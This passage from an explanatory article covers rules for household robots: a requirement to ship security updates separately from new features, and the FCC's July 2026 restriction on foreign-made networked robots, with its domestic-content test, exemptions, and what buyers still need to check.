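Makers must also deliver security updates separately from new features where technically possible. A family could then install a security fix without receiving a new object-handling model. A new model would be a reason to restart the robot's trial with the dishwasher. The act does little to protect people from a partner who knows the password.

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) restricted new foreign-made robots on 28 July 2026. The rule names no country, although The Decoder describes it as a ban on Chinese robots. It covers any robot that doesn't count as a domestic product. According to Mondaq's *FCC Updates Covered List To Include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), a domestic product is made in the United States, and domestic parts make up more than 65% of the cost of its components. A humanoid assembled in California from mostly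 imported motors could therefore count as foreign.

New models covered by the rule can't get the authorisation they need for import or sale unless the government grants an exemption. The rule applies to vacuums and lawnmowers as well as humanoids, if they weigh more than 2 kg with their dock and connect to a network. It excludes medical robots and mobility aids regulated by the Food and Drug Administration.

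Shops can still sell models that were already authorised, and people can keep the robots they own. The Hacker News reports that makers may send those robots security updates until at least 1 January 2029. If the FCC let that permission lapse, the robots already in people's homes could become less secure.

The restriction is based on where robots come from, and the FCC doesn't test how well they protect an account. A buyer still has to find out whether a robot works without the maker's servers, how long the maker will supply security updates, and whether someone must be standing next to the robot to change who is in charge of it.
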